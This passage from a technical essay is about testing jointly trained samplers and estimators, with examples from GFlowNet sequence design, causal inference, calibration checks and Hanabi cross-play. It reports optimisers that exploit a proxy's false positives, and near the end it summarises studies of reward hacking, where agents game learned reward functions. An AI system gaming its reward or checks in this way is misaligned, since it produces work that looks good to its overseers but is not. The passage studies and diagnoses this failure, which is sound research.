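1. Fit a *proxy*, a network that predicts a sequence's score, to all the sequences measured so far.
2. Train the GFlowNet with the proxy's prediction, plus a bonus for uncertainty, as its reward.
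3. Draw a batch of sequences from the GFlowNet and measure them.
4. Add the measurements to the dataset.

The residual never changes the proxy, so the sampler cannot influence the proxy through gradients. It can still influence the proxy through the data, because it picks which sequences get measured, but an outside measurement determines what the proxy learns about them.

Only the sampler can therefore adapt, by exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 sequences out of a billion are good, and the proxy scores them all highly but also gives the same high score to one in every 10,000 bad sequences. The proxy is right on 99.99% of sequences but has about 100,000 false positives, so a sampler that matches it perfectly, with zero residual, draws a good sequence only about 1% of the time.

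Something like this seems to have happened with GFP, a fluorescent protein of 237 amino acids. The data were mutations of a single natural protein. GFlowNet-AL's best sequences scored 0.05, while COMs, a more cautious method, scored 0.831. Jain and colleagues attribute GFlowNet-AL's low score to "spurious modes" in the proxy that the true reward lacks. The three methods that scored above 0.7 all stayed fairly close to known sequences (4 to 10 on the paper's novelty measure, against 32 for GFlowNet-AL). These numbers were corrected after publication, when the researchers found that the GFP results were sensitive to the proxy's initialization.

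The GFP test had only one round, so the proxy was never retrained on measurements of its false positives. A test on eight-letter DNA sequences also had one round, but GFlowNet-AL did well there, scoring 0.84 against 0.74 for the best rival. The starting data in that test covered half of all possible sequences, so the proxy had little opportunity to go wrong. Peptide design had ten rounds, and GFlowNet-AL nearly matched the best score (0.932 against 0.938) with almost twice the diversity.

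In *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared the proxy's predictions with true scores. They started from 1,024 similar DNA sequences in a space small enough that experiments had already measured every sequence. The proxy was accurate on those 1,024, but its correlation with the true scores fell for sequences further from them.

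One remedy keeps the sampler close to measured sequences. The method takes a high-scoring measured sequence, masks each position with probability $\delta$, and has the GFlowNet fill in the gaps. For proteins of 238 amino acids, $\delta$ is set to 0.05, which masks about 12 positions on average, and it is lowered for sequences on which several copies of the proxy disagree. On GFP, this found better sequences than any in the starting data, which most competing methods failed to do.

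The restriction reduces exploitation of the proxy, but it also makes the sampler much less likely to find a good sequence unlike any measured one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't repair the proxy. How cautious to be probably depends on the number of rounds left. A sequence from a region where the proxy is uncertain is informative if somebody will measure it and retrain the proxy, but in the last round it is useful only if the sequence itself turns out to be good.

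### Different data for each component

Statisticians face a related problem. Suppose they want to know how much a drug helps, and must first estimate how age and illness affect recovery. If they use the same patients for both steps, errors in the first estimate are correlated with the noise in the second. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022) calls this "double-dipping" and notes that the remedy, using different patients for each step, goes back nearly half a century.

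*Sample splitting* uses half of the patients for each step, so the final estimate uses only part of the data, as *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) notes. *Cross-fitting* swaps the halves, repeats the calculation and averages the results. In a simulation in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), cross-fitting removed a substantial bias and left the spread of the estimates about the same.

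Splitting the data guards against memorization by the sampler and estimator. Suppose they train on half the data, 100 noisy numbers, and the sampler gives each number its own cause. The estimator can then fit every number almost perfectly. But the numbers in the other half match none of the 100 causes, so testing on them reveals the memorization.

Even when the data is split, though, the sampler can still affect the estimator through the draws it trains on. A sampler that always picks the first cause does so on both halves, and an estimator trained on its draws loses the second cause whichever half they come from. In the two-moment example, the correlation shrank even with unlimited data.

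*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) gives a reason to expect this limit. In its simulations, cross-fitting helped relatively little unless the final step also used an *orthogonal* score, a formula in which small errors from the first step have almost no effect. An ordinary M-step is not orthogonal. In the mixture with feature probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an exact sampler attributes 90% of the 1s and 10% of the 0s to the first cause. If it attributes 80% and 20% instead, the M-step moves the first cause's probability from 0.9 to 0.8. The sampler's error of 0.1 passes to the estimator in full, whereas an orthogonal score would leave an error nearer 0.01. Accept-or-reject tests and importance weights come closest to keeping the sampler's errors out of the estimator, because they correct the draws before the estimator learns from them.

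### Calibration checks

*Simulation-based calibration* is a standard test of Bayesian software, and it sounds like a good test for a jointly trained pair.

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior.
2. Generate a dataset from the model under that hypothesis.
3. Give the dataset to the sampler and take many draws from its posterior.
4. Record where the original hypothesis ranks among the draws.

If the sampler is correct, the original hypothesis is one more draw from the posterior, so over many repetitions it takes every rank among the sampler's draws equally often. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) lists published uses of this check with variational inference and neural posterior networks.

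The result depends on what generates the data in step 2. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) distinguishes the model that generates the data from the model that the inference assumes. The ranks are uniform if the two models are identical and the inference is exact. When the learned estimator generates the data, the two models are identical by construction, so a co-adapted pair passes.

After joint training, the estimator gave the dataset a likelihood of 0.632 under hypothesis A and 0.316 under hypothesis B, and the sampler gave A and B probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. In 10,000 runs of the learned estimator, split evenly between the hypotheses, the dataset appears 3,160 times under A and 1,580 times under B. A accounts for two-thirds of these appearances, matching the sampler's probability. In 10,000 runs of the true process, the dataset appears 4,000 times under A and 1,000 times under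 B. A's share is then 80%, so the sampler fails this test.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) notes that the method checks only the computation and does not guarantee that the model can capture the truth. Radev and colleagues traced an error to their likelihood network by running the check on data from both the simulator and that network, but this comparison requires a real simulator.

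The check can also miss ordinary sampler errors. A sampler that ignores the data and always draws from the prior produces uniform ranks, because the original hypothesis also came from the prior. Ranking by a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood, reveals the error.

*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that simulation-based calibration (SBC) takes a lot of computation because it requires fitting the model many times. GFlowNet-EM's sampler takes the observation as an input, so testing it would need only one training run. DAG-GFlowNet and JSP-GFN train on a single dataset and would need a new run for each simulated dataset. The published experiments with these three systems use other checks, though someone may have tried SBC elsewhere. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that tests inference around the observed dataset instead of across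 the whole range the prior allows, and applies it to a neural posterior network among other cases.

### Held-out data and known answers

Tests that use something from outside the pair work better. The table applies five tests to three faulty pairs: A and B after joint training, the mixture that lost its second cause, and a pair with two names swapped throughout, such as "influenza" and "measles".

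| Test | A and B | Lost cause | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Calibration, data from the learned estimator | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Calibration, data from the true process | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Held-out likelihood | Fails, but only with thousands of observations | Passes with one feature, fails with two | Passes |
| Swap with an independently trained pair | Fails unless both drifted alike | Fails unless both lost the same cause | Fails unless both swapped the same names |

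Held-out likelihood is the easiest of these tests to compute on real data, but it can be weak. The true process produces A and B's dataset with probability 0.5, and the co-adapted estimator gives it probability 0.474. Detecting that difference would take a couple of thousand fresh observations, even though the co-trained pair's posterior for A is 0.667 instead of the correct 0.8. The likelihood estimate also has to come from something other than the co-trained sampler, such as the exact sum over parse trees for GFlowNet-EM's simpler grammars.

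The test is stronger if the held-out data come from new conditions. A graph in which protein 1 affects protein 2 can fit passive measurements exactly as well as one with the arrow reversed. But if a chemical blocks protein 1, only the first graph predicts a change in protein 2. Deleu and colleagues tested JSP-GFN on perturbations that were absent from its training data. Its negative log-likelihood was 26,790, slightly worse than the 25,780 of the better Markov chain. On held-out data for 61 genes, it did much better, with about 265,000 against 1,073,000.

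Testing whether the sampler and estimator recover a known truth, as with enumerated graphs or Ising couplings, detects any kind of error. This test works only on problems that somebody built or solved in advance, so passing it is evidence for the training method but not for a particular sampler and estimator trained on real data.

### Replacing one partner

One test for co-adaptation that doesn't require knowing the right answer comes from research on agents that learn to cooperate. These agents are usually tested on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. Agents that train together often invent private conventions. In one example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint of "blue" means that the partner should play its leftmost card. That pair scores highly with the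 convention, but no one else would understand it. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls such conventions "arbitrary handshakes".

The test for co-adaptation is *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) found that agents trained with the SAD method played well with their own partners but failed with every other SAD agent. The paper's proposed training method, other-play, significantly improved cross-play.

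Cross-play can be applied to a sampler and an estimator by training two pairs separately and measuring the residual between one pair's sampler and the other's estimator. In the worked example, the first pair's sampler started at 0.5/0.5 and ended at 0.667/0.333. The second pair's sampler started at 0.2/0.8, and its estimator ended with likelihoods of 0.4 for both hypotheses. Each pair has a residual of zero on its own, but the first sampler, with its own $Z$, has residuals of 0.46 for A and −0.24 for B against the second estimator. Two pairs with a fixed, correct likelihood would both end at 0.8/0.2 and pass this test.

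The swap can reveal meaning error that no likelihood test would detect. If one run associates a rash with "influenza" and another with "measles", the two samplers disagree about every patient with a rash. In a mixture with numbered causes, two runs may simply number the same causes differently. This is harmless but produces the same disagreement, so the causes have to be matched across runs before the test.

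A failed swap does not show which pair is wrong, and a swap can pass because both pairs made the same mistake. For example, two Predictors that learned from the same documents could both take "toxic" to mean "generally believed toxic". The test gets weaker as the runs share more. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) questions whether varying the random seed is enough to test cooperating agents, since implementation details might matter too.

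A one-sided version freezes the estimator and trains a new sampler from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) did this with reward functions learned from human preferences, which are usually trained alongside the agent they reward. Some of these rewards couldn't train a new agent even though the original agent had done well, so evaluating only the original agent would miss the problem. The severity depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of behaviour in its training data.

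*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the test to a method that corrects a faulty reward using human feedback. New agents reached near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance worsened when the new agent trained for many more steps than the agent originally trained with the reward. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as the original, which avoids the failure but doesn't correct the reward. The Boltzmann machines that produced good digits only when sampled with the chain length used in training had much the same fault.

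A new sampler can't reveal a cause that the estimator has already lost, such as the second cause in the mixture. Only a second estimator that had kept both causes would show the disagreement.

The published experiments on EB-GFN and GFlowNet-EM do not include a swap between independently trained pairs, although others may have tried one. The closest is Hu and colleagues' frozen-grammar experiment, but it didn't test whether a grammar had adapted to its first sampler. For variational autoencoders, Cremer and colleagues came closer by measuring how badly a Gaussian fits the posterior of a decoder trained with a flexible encoder. The swap test on a GFlowNet would take one extra training run, plus the time to compute residuals between the two pairs.
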